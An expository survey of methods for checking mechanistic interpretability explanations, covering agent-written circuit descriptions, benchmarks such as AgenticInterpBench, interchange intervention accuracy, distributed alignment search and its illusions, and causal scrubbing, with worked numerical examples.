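The easiest way to check an account is to compare it with one that experts have already published. In March 2026 researchers did this for six circuits. Two perform IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The tasks of the other four are picking a year later than a given one, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box.

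The researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit. For each component, the agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token predictions. It had to propose several hypotheses, test them on the given prompts and new ones, and settle on a single description. A second step grouped the components by function. A judge model, GPT-5, then compared the descriptions with the published ones.

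The agent's text looked competitive with the experts', but a one-shot version that couldn't run further experiments or revise its hypothesis did about as well. Either the extra experiments contributed little, or comparing the final texts can't reveal what they contributed. The researchers stress the second possibility, because two analysts can arrive at the same sentence in very different ways, and only one of them may have tested it.

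The published descriptions were also an unreliable standard. One head that the literature calls a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples of ordinary text. The label may still be right for the prompts on which the experts studied the head, but a reader can't tell from the label alone that it applies only to those prompts. In the box-tracking circuit, the experts described 40 heads as fetching the object from the box in question. Only 12 of them attended most to the correct object in more than half of 500 examples. One of the others did so in 17% of examples, and in 66% its output most strongly favoured a wrong object. An agent that described this head accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

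Memorisation makes agreement still harder to interpret. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads exactly as Wang and colleagues published them, and added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token class. During the analysis, Claude never indicated that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, though one description of head 9.9 contained the phrase "name mover". GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit.

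A language model can reproduce a circuit's description without having memorised the circuit. Claude did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, yet it often outlined an algorithm much like the published one. There are a limited number of plausible ways to track objects in boxes, so an informed guess can be credited as a finding.

To see how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed the real IOI results with randomly shuffled ones:

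shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Quality dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the descriptions did depend on evidence. Below that level, quality barely changed, perhaps because memory filled the gaps or because the pattern was still visible through the noise.

Another risk of fluent text is that it can attribute a whole circuit's work to one head, as the agent's longer account of head 9.9 did. The agent called the head a "human recipient identification" mechanism that picks out the person who is not acting, and added that this makes evolutionary sense. In Wang and colleagues' account, the choice of person depends on the S-inhibition heads.

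### Scoring the groups instead of the text

The same researchers proposed a score that needs no expert text. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. The score works as follows:

1. Swap the matrices that determine where the two heads read, and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when nothing changes.
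2. Restore the heads, swap the matrices that determine what they write, and measure again.
3. Average the two results over 40 prompts to get the distance between the heads.
4. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated. A negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table gives averages, and each figure for the agent and the one-shot version covers several runs.

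| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones in every case, though for object colours they scored barely above zero. Neither automated version consistently scored higher than the other, and both varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each reached 0.30, well above the experts' score. For four of the five circuits, higher scores went with closer agreement with the published groups, but for Pythia the two were almost unrelated.

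Unlike the judge model, this score measures the network, but it ignores the agent's written descriptions. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as verb detectors would lose no points. The researchers present the score as a proof of concept, and it covers only attention heads.

### Circuits whose roles are known in advance

Khan and colleagues avoided unreliable reference texts by using networks with known mechanisms. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small circuits with 163 components. Each circuit began as a RASP program that a compiler turned into a transformer. Earlier researchers had retrained these transformers so that their weights resemble those of ordinary models while each step of the program stays in a known component. Khan and colleagues left out two IOI circuits because a language model might remember the answers.

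The agent receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It must tag each component as an indicator (detects a property of one token), aggregator (summarises several positions), router (moves content between positions), mapper (transforms each position separately) or combiner (merges several signals). It must also write a note on what each component does in this task and describe the task as a whole. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models.

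| Model | Correct tags | Quality of notes | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In the benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLP layers are mappers and 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators, so tagging every MLP layer as a mapper and every head as an aggregator, without examining any network, would score 104/163, or 0.64. Writing the notes is a harder test, and even the best model averaged only 0.59 on a scale that gives half credit for a partly correct note.

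Two language models scored the notes and task descriptions, and each text received the lower of the two scores. On a sample of ten tasks, the models agreed well with human judges, with Cohen's kappa at 0.76 for notes and 0.80 for task descriptions (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The scores therefore seem to measure whether a text matches the reference, but they don't measure whether the agent has any evidence for it. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing stage, the scores for Claude's notes fell only from 0.58 to 0.51, and those for GPT-5.4's notes from 0.46 to 0.45.

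A comparison with Claude Code, a general coding agent with no prescribed routine, makes the problem clearer. On 31 of the tasks, its task descriptions scored 0.767, the same as HyVE's. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

The models also had trouble at different stages. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, which human raters scored at 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests scored 1.24. On the addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, human raters judged eight of Claude's ten component descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini, which had written the best notes on the benchmark, often mistook a component for a cause because its output resembled the answer. Ten components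 are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal is a reason not to expect benchmark scores to carry over to naturally trained networks.

### Putting causal evidence into the sentence

Another approach is to generate each sentence from the results of interventions. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, patched the heads of GPT-2 small on 50 IOI prompts and kept the six with the largest effects, which accounted for 61.4% of the logit difference. A fixed template or a language model then turned the numbers into text. The template's sentence attributes the prediction of Mary to two name movers with "high attention", while the language model's version includes the amounts for head 9.9, which gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John 7.0%.

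Mahale scored the cited heads on two measures. Sufficiency is their summed contribution as a share of the logit difference, and comprehensiveness is the share of the logit difference lost when the heads are ablated. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen by patching | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Six chosen by attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
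| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

The perfect sufficiency is hard to reconcile with the figure of 61.4% for the same six heads, unless the two calculations count contributions differently. The last row is a bigger problem, because random heads had almost the same F1 as the heads that the sentences cite, and ablating them did slightly more damage. Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had also found. If so, "because head 9.9 attends to Mary" is too strong, and a more accurate sentence would add that other heads can take over.

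These scores depend only on which heads a sentence cites, not on its wording. Mahale therefore graded the text separately, and the language model scored 99% to the template's 60%. The five criteria were whether the text named specific heads, gave attention percentages, and mentioned the prediction, the indirect object and the subject. None of them covered whether the causal explanation was true. The template lost points for leaving out percentages and John's name.

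The model's confidence in its answer also does not help a reader decide which sentences to trust, since its correlation with comprehensiveness was 0.009. In about a third of the prompts, ablating the cited heads removed less than 15% of the logit difference. Head 10.10, which was missing from the list, was among the top contributors in 82% of the failures, but adding it lowered F1 to 34.4%.

### Checking the text against the network

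Reviewers who read only the text of a study face the same difficulty as the judge models. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates interpretability research by rerunning its code. Across 30 pieces of research, the agent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. When it had no access to the code, or was not allowed to run it, agreement fell to about 45%. The full agent found 67 of the experts' 87 problems and 51 others. One study's validation code, for instance, checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task.

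Researchers can also score a description against measurements. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to describe a group of neurons and another to predict, from that description alone, how strongly each input token drives the group or how much the group raises each possible output. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured values. For eight groups in a circuit that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 on inputs and 0.648 on outputs. The language model's averaged 0.774 and 0.812, though it had 20 attempts at each and only the best counted.

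In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that scores for descriptions of single features depend heavily on how the evaluation is set up, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *automating interpretability with agents* reports that an agent able to test its hypotheses only matched a simpler pipeline, and that human experts scored below both. The experts' descriptions may have been worse, or the score may measure something other than how good an explanation is.

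Interventions give a more direct check. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The automatic labels identified that step in 97 of 100 prompts, and suppressing the labelled features made the right answer less likely. For arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew.

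In another experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of its answers. Setting a group labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the rate to 88%, as a reader would expect from the label. Setting a group labelled "medication safety deflection" to zero should also have raised it, but the rate fell to 0%.

To run this check, someone must first turn the label into a prediction, and two readers may do that differently. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) argues more generally that natural-language descriptions "lack formal verifiability" and cannot replace a component in the model's computation.

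## Stating the account as a causal model and testing it by swapping internal values

Readers of the same causal model will all derive the same prediction of what the network should output after a given change to its internals, whereas two readers can draw different predictions from the same sentence. Anyone can then make that change and compare the network's output with the prediction.

### Two accounts of a network that adds three numbers

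Suppose a network receives a, b and c and always outputs their sum. Its outputs reveal nothing about the order in which it adds, so two analysts propose different accounts:

- Left-first: P = a + b, then Y = P + c
- Right-first: Q = b + c, then Y = a + Q

To test either account, the analyst goes through these steps:

1. Choose the variables and the rule for each, as above.
2. Align each internal variable with a place in the network, such as a layer, a group of neurons or a direction in the activations.
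3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
4. Patch the source's activation at the chosen place into the network's run on the base.
5. Do the same in the causal model: compute the variable on the source, insert its value into the calculation for the base, and compare the two outputs.
6. Repeat for many pairs. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. The left-first account predicts that P becomes 9 and the output 9 + 3 = 12. The right-first account predicts that Q becomes 12 and the output 1 + 12 = 13. Two other results are possible as well:

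| Output after the swap | What the place contributes to the sum |
|---|---|
| 6 | nothing |
| 12 | a + b |
| 13 | b + c |
| 16 | all three numbers |

With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the test no longer works. The left-first account still predicts 12, but the right-first account now predicts 1 + 11 = 12 too. To see when this happens, write the source as (a′, b′, c′):

left-first prediction = a′ + b′ + c

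right-first prediction = a + b′ + c′

difference = (a′ − a) − (c′ − c)

A pair of inputs distinguishes the two accounts only if a and c change by different amounts; the value of b doesn't matter. Varying only b therefore can't show which account is right, however many pairs are run, even though it looks like the cleanest experiment. Random digits from 0 to 9 work much better, because the changes in a and c are equal in only 6.7% of pairs. The right-first account would score the same 6.7% by chance at a place that really holds a + b.

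An output of 12 shows that a and b take effect through this place, but not that the network has already added them there. The place might hold them as separate numbers that a later layer adds, and swapping both would still give 12. The analyst would have to swap smaller parts of the place to find out.

### The formal definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network as a causal model, L, whose variables are its individual activations. The analyst's account is a second, smaller causal model, H. An alignment links the two by assigning each variable X in H a set of network variables, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that converts their values into a value of X. The sets cannot overlap, but the alignment can leave some network variables unused.

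H is a constructive causal abstraction of the network L if the two agree under every corresponding intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses this as a requirement that translating the network's state into H and then intervening on H gives the same result as intervening in the network and then translating. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not establish where the network represents each variable. The alignment specifies those locations.

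Nobody can test every intervention on a large network, so analysts use values that actual inputs produce. For N pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[ L(b, Π_X ← its value on s) = H(b, X ← its value on s) ]

where 1[…] counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to a model's choice of pronouns, takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

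Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that the formula uses only H's output after the swap, not H's rules, so two different algorithms that give the same outputs on the tested swaps get the same score. They used this to build a method that needs no algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the analyst lists the four possible labels and states that a swap should move the answer to the label in the source's position. On a standard benchmark, this worked about as well as training on answers from a full algorithm. The method can locate a variable for the position of the right option, but it does not show how the network found that option.

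### Searching for the place

The variable may not be stored in any single neuron. Suppose the adding network has two hidden neurons with activations a + b + c and a + b − c, and outputs the first. The activations are (6, 0) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (16, 2) on the source input (4, 5, 7). Swapping in the source value of the first neuron gives an output of 16, and swapping in that of the second gives 6, but the left-first account predicts 12. The network still represents a + b, as the average of the two neurons.

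To swap along a direction v of length 1, the analyst changes only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the new activation is (6, 0) + (6, 6) = (12, 6), and the network outputs 12. The left-first account was right, although swapping single neurons could not have shown this.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. It rotates the activation space, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

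h_new = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·h_source, the rest from R·h_base)

Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation R, not the network's weights, to bring the network's output after the swap as close as possible to the causal model's output. A variant called Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap.

DAS searches for the rotation that scores best on its training pairs, so a high score on those pairs is weak evidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the boundless variant to look for the incoming carry in four-digit arithmetic. In each pair, the carry into one column differed but the carry out of it did not, so swapping the incoming carry should change only one digit of the answer. On held-out problems, the best swaps produced exactly the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.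 These low scores are evidence against a carry stored in a linear subspace at the places searched, but the models could still hold a carry elsewhere or in another form.

### What a middling score hides

An IIA of 0.78 might mean that the account is slightly wrong on every input, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and useless on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart.

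1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right, so that its errors don't count against the account.
2. Find a candidate place for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph whose points are inputs. Join two inputs if swapping gives the predicted output in both directions. Then look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible pairs are joined.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input, and see which properties it relies on.

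Li and colleagues first trained a version of GPT-2 small to evaluate "(R and S) or T", where R, S and T are simple comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. The network was right on 99.7% of test cases. They deliberately began with an overly simple causal model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS located this variable in the network with an IIA of about 0.78.

If R, S and T are independent, a place with no effect would score 0.53, because random pairs often have the same answer. Under the same assumption, a place that carried only T would score 13/16, or about 0.81. The observed score is close to 0.81, which suggests that the place carries only T. In one bucket "R and S" was always false, so the answer was T, and in the other it was always true. Swaps worked within each bucket but often failed between them, which supports this reading.

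The split showed that the causal model needed "R and S" as a separate variable. DAS then found a place for this variable with a nearly perfect score, and an earlier place with a lower score. Bucketing the earlier place separated out R. The researchers had recovered the whole structure starting from the output alone, along with evidence that the model computes "(R and S) or T" and not the logically equivalent "(R or T) and (S or T)".

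The second example is a small Gemma model that reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model tracks the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions. Nearly all of the inputs in the good bucket asked about the first three statements or the last one. When a classifier selected inputs using only the position, the hypothesis had an IIA of 90% on them. When the classifier used features from inside the model, the IIA was 98%. An analyst can therefore keep the hypothesis and specify which inputs it applies to.

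The third result is harder to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country or time zone. The held-out IIA was 14.3%, but English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed buckets with scores around 98%. These high scores are weak evidence because, when both cities are English-speaking, the causal model predicts that swapping the language changes nothing, so a subspace with no effect would pass. The bucket in which "R and S" is always true has the same problem, since the answer is always "true". Li and colleagues concluded that the subspace separates a few large language groups but does not represent language in general. Before trusting a bucket's score, an analyst should count how many of its swaps the causal model predicts will change the output.

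### How sure the score is

An IIA is also an estimate from a sample. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed attaching statistical guarantees to it. The analyst first states which inputs and which interventions the score is about. If the number of pairs n is fixed beforehand, a standard bound says how many are enough:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 pairs and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445.

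Most analysts don't fix the sample size in advance. They watch the score as it comes in and may stop when it looks good, which invalidates the bound. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version divides δ among all possible stopping points, which widens the interval. After 1,000 pairs the margin is about 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a test of fixed size. A second version gives narrower intervals when the results vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments.

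An analyst can also use the method to search for failures. If one kind of swap seems suspicious, the analyst can sample it, for example, three times as often as the stated distribution would and give each of those results a third of the weight, so the final score still refers to the original distribution. An analyst who tests K candidates and reports the best one can divide δ by K to account for the selection.

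Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping some of the 512 units in one layer. When the tests swapped each kept unit's value with probability 0.5, the best version agreed with the full network 68.9% of the time. At probability 0.1, the same version agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. These figures can't be interpreted without the swap probability.

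Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2 small's behaviour on the indirect-object task returns when a circuit's heads are restored. Circuits of between 3 and 13 heads all recovered 96% or 97%, and 110 runs were enough to certify at least 90% for the smallest. These certificates are sound, but they give little reason to prefer one circuit over another. Asiaee states that the method measures a score reliably but does not establish that the explanation has the right causal structure. In the adding network, an analyst who always changed a and c by the same amount could certify both the left-first and the right-first account.

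### Directions that work for the wrong reason

DAS needs only a direction that changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a direction may play no part in the network's normal computation. Their smallest example has three hidden units and outputs its input x unchanged:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·h₂ + h₃

The first unit records x, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. Suppose we swap values along an equal mix of the first two units, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction carried x. This happens because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally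 zero.

Large models have plenty of room for this. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 directions in its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect-object task to look for a direction that records whether Mary or John comes first. They searched the layer 8 MLP neurons, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter, and the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a 100% fall means the model on average no longer prefers either name.

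| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

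The disconnected part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect later computation. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual-stream direction is genuine and the MLP direction is an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a disconnected part. They applied the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is responsible for the output. With the unit's disconnected part removed, a swap from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct unit seemed to fail the test.

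That calculation is flawed because removing part of the direction shortens it to a length of about 0.45, while the swapping formula assumes a length of 1. When the direction is rescaled to length 1, it gives 5 and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two in this network, so Wu and colleagues were right to doubt it here, though not for the reason they gave. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction the faithful one.

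Wu and colleagues objected more simply that the GPT-2 result, with an IIA of 4.2%, was a failure to find the variable, and that no one using IIA would have accepted that direction. The logit measure made the result look better than it was. Under that measure, a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of roughly 50%, though the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure on the ground that several components often share one signal, so a component that shifts the odds halfway matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

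The reply's appeal to natural variation in ignored directions does not explain the first row of the table, where swapping all the MLP neurons, including those directions, fails to move the model towards the other name. Perhaps the layer holds two signals about name order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues considered this possibility but found it implausible, since their argument implies that similar directions exist in every MLP layer between two communicating components. In either case, swapping the whole component is an easy check that would have pointed to a problem.

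The two groups agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues found a direction there with an IIA of about 70% and used DAS to trace where it comes from. IIA was 11% just before layer 8 and 69% just after, and most of the increase came from the attention heads. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads, lowered IIA most. But those two heads together reached less than 20%, so the information seems to be spread over more heads than the role diagram suggests.

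Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts.

### When the alignment map does the work

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. Causal abstraction does not require this. In principle, an analyst could apply any reversible function to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and reverse the function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

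1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third conditions. If every input leaves a unique trace, a complicated enough function can in effect identify the base and source inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network produce it. The network then contributes little beyond a record of its input.

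The theorem does not apply to the two-neuron adding network because the network breaks the second condition. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give the activations (6, 0), yet the right-first account predicts different outputs for them after the same swap, so no function could make the network fit that account. Transformers are less likely to break this condition, since Sutter and colleagues showed that transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different inputs different activations.

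In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as the map and tested a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, in which one variable records the order of the names. The algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In another task, which compares two pairs of values, a linear map worked well in early layers and much worse in the third. This difference disappeared with the more flexible map, so the results no longer gave evidence about where the tested model keeps the variable.

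New inputs can expose such a fit, but only if they differ from the training data in the right way. The flexible maps did well on unseen sentences that used familiar names, so a random split of the data would have missed the problem. The IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's score rose over training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the flexible map scored near 100% from the start. Even so, the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.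 Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where the analyst has reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but the IIA itself cannot justify either choice.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), by a group with several of the same members, reported that linear maps can mislead too. It begins with the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose one direction in a model separates "man" (−3) from "woman" (+3) but has no influence on the verb, and another sets the verb to singular (−1) or plural (+1). "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), and the same sentence with "woman" gives (3, −1). Swapping from the second into the first along a direction halfway between the two yields (0, 2), and the model continues with "are". The swap turns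 a difference in gender into a change in the verb, although the model itself never connects them.

This resembles Makelov and colleagues' example, except that the model uses the direction controlling the verb all the time, so a check for silent directions would not catch the error. Sutter and colleagues found such features in pretrained models, for agreement between words and for two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. In the example with "man" and "woman", an analyst could find the error without any swap, because the hypothesis also implies that the model should write "the woman next to the counter are", and it doesn't. A false account that gives the right answers on ordinary sentences would pass that check too.

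## Testing an account by resampling, and rival accounts that pass the same tests

Tuning an alignment with gradient descent can create the agreement that the analyst wants to measure. Causal scrubbing, an older test, involves no training and scores a whole explanation at once instead of one variable at a time. The AI safety group Redwood Research published it in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. The analyst replaces every activation with one that should work equally well if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

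### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis has three parts, according to Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*: a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the interpretation, and a map that assigns each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. In their example, a network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A records whether the first number is above 3, B records whether the second is above 3, and D records whether at least one of them is. The third number and a further component, C, do not matter. The test then goes as follows:

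1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The final output will count as right or wrong by this input's correct answer.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should record "yes" for the reference, so choose any other input for which it should also record "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. Build D's activation for (8, 0, 4) from further swaps. Take A from any input whose first number is above 3, and B from any input whose second number is not.
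4. Supply everything that the hypothesis leaves out, such as C, or the second and third numbers where they enter A, from random inputs.
5. Compute the output, and repeat with many reference inputs.

A single run can therefore mix activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the mixture should do no harm. With L for the loss, a measure of the network's average error, the usual score is

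share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network)

where L_shuffled is the loss after the analyst shuffles the network's outputs among the inputs. The score is 100% if the swaps cost nothing, and it can also fall below zero or rise above 100%.

In an interchange intervention, the account being tested predicts how the output will change when a variable's value is changed, whereas in causal scrubbing every swap should leave the output unchanged. Chan and colleagues give another reason to swap in real activations instead of zeros. A network may have a backup component that takes over when the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main component would then make it look unimportant, but an activation from another input would not trigger the backup.

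### Scores for two familiar explanations

Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In this account, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Another head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The test recovered 93% of performance with these claims alone. It recovered 88% after adding details about how the first two heads get their information, 84% after instead adding details about the depth check, and 72% with both sets of details.

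The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. This is worse than the 0.57 loss of a rule that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of balance, since about 26% of the strings are balanced. The scrubbed network is still more accurate than a rule that always answers "unbalanced", at 82% against 74%. Its loss is high because it makes confident mistakes, which the loss penalizes heavily. The explanation therefore looks useful when judged by accuracy and worse than nothing when judged by loss.

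*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the other test, which used a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The researchers chose text positions where repeating an earlier pattern tends to help prediction, such as "Mrs. Durs" after an earlier "Dursley". Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with outputs from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that increase.

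The first hypothesis was the simple induction circuit, with queries and values taken only from token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and keys only from the previous-token head. It recovered 35% and was then revised four times. Some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads had guessed a similar figure, so they apparently did not consider the simple account complete.

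| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include all first-layer heads, with attention patterns from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Also run four first-layer heads without restrictions for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
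| 4. As 2, but in queries treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision helped because first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token and change its representation in a regular way, which the induction heads rely on. The second allows for matches of several tokens in a row, as in "Mrs. Durs", where both " D" and "urs" match the earlier name. The third deals with heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token, whose average attention pattern is therefore a poor guide to any particular text. These copies all have the same embedding, so attending to them has the same effect as attending to the current token, as the fourth revision claims. The researchers preferred the fourth to the third, although it scored lower, because it makes a more specific claim about what the heads do.

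In every row, the score for all three claims together is within two percentage points of the product of their separate scores. For the simple circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. An analyst who tests claims one at a time can therefore overestimate how well the whole account holds up. If the pattern holds elsewhere, three claims that each recover 90% would together recover about 73%.

It is less clear what counts as a good score. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote of these percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Another commenter worried that the test is too strict a standard for calling something a circuit. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the Redwood Research team, later wrote that the work had mainly contributed negative results, which had led the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris also recommended judging methods by how much they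 help with practical tasks instead.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

Because the score is an average, errors can cancel. Suppose a network should output a + b, where a is a whole number from 0 to 9 and b is either 0 or 3. It always outputs a + b + 3, so its error is always 3. An analyst wrongly proposes that the network ignores b. Causal scrubbing then replaces b with the value from a random input, b′. For a = 5, there are four equally likely cases:

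| b | b′ | Output | Correct answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

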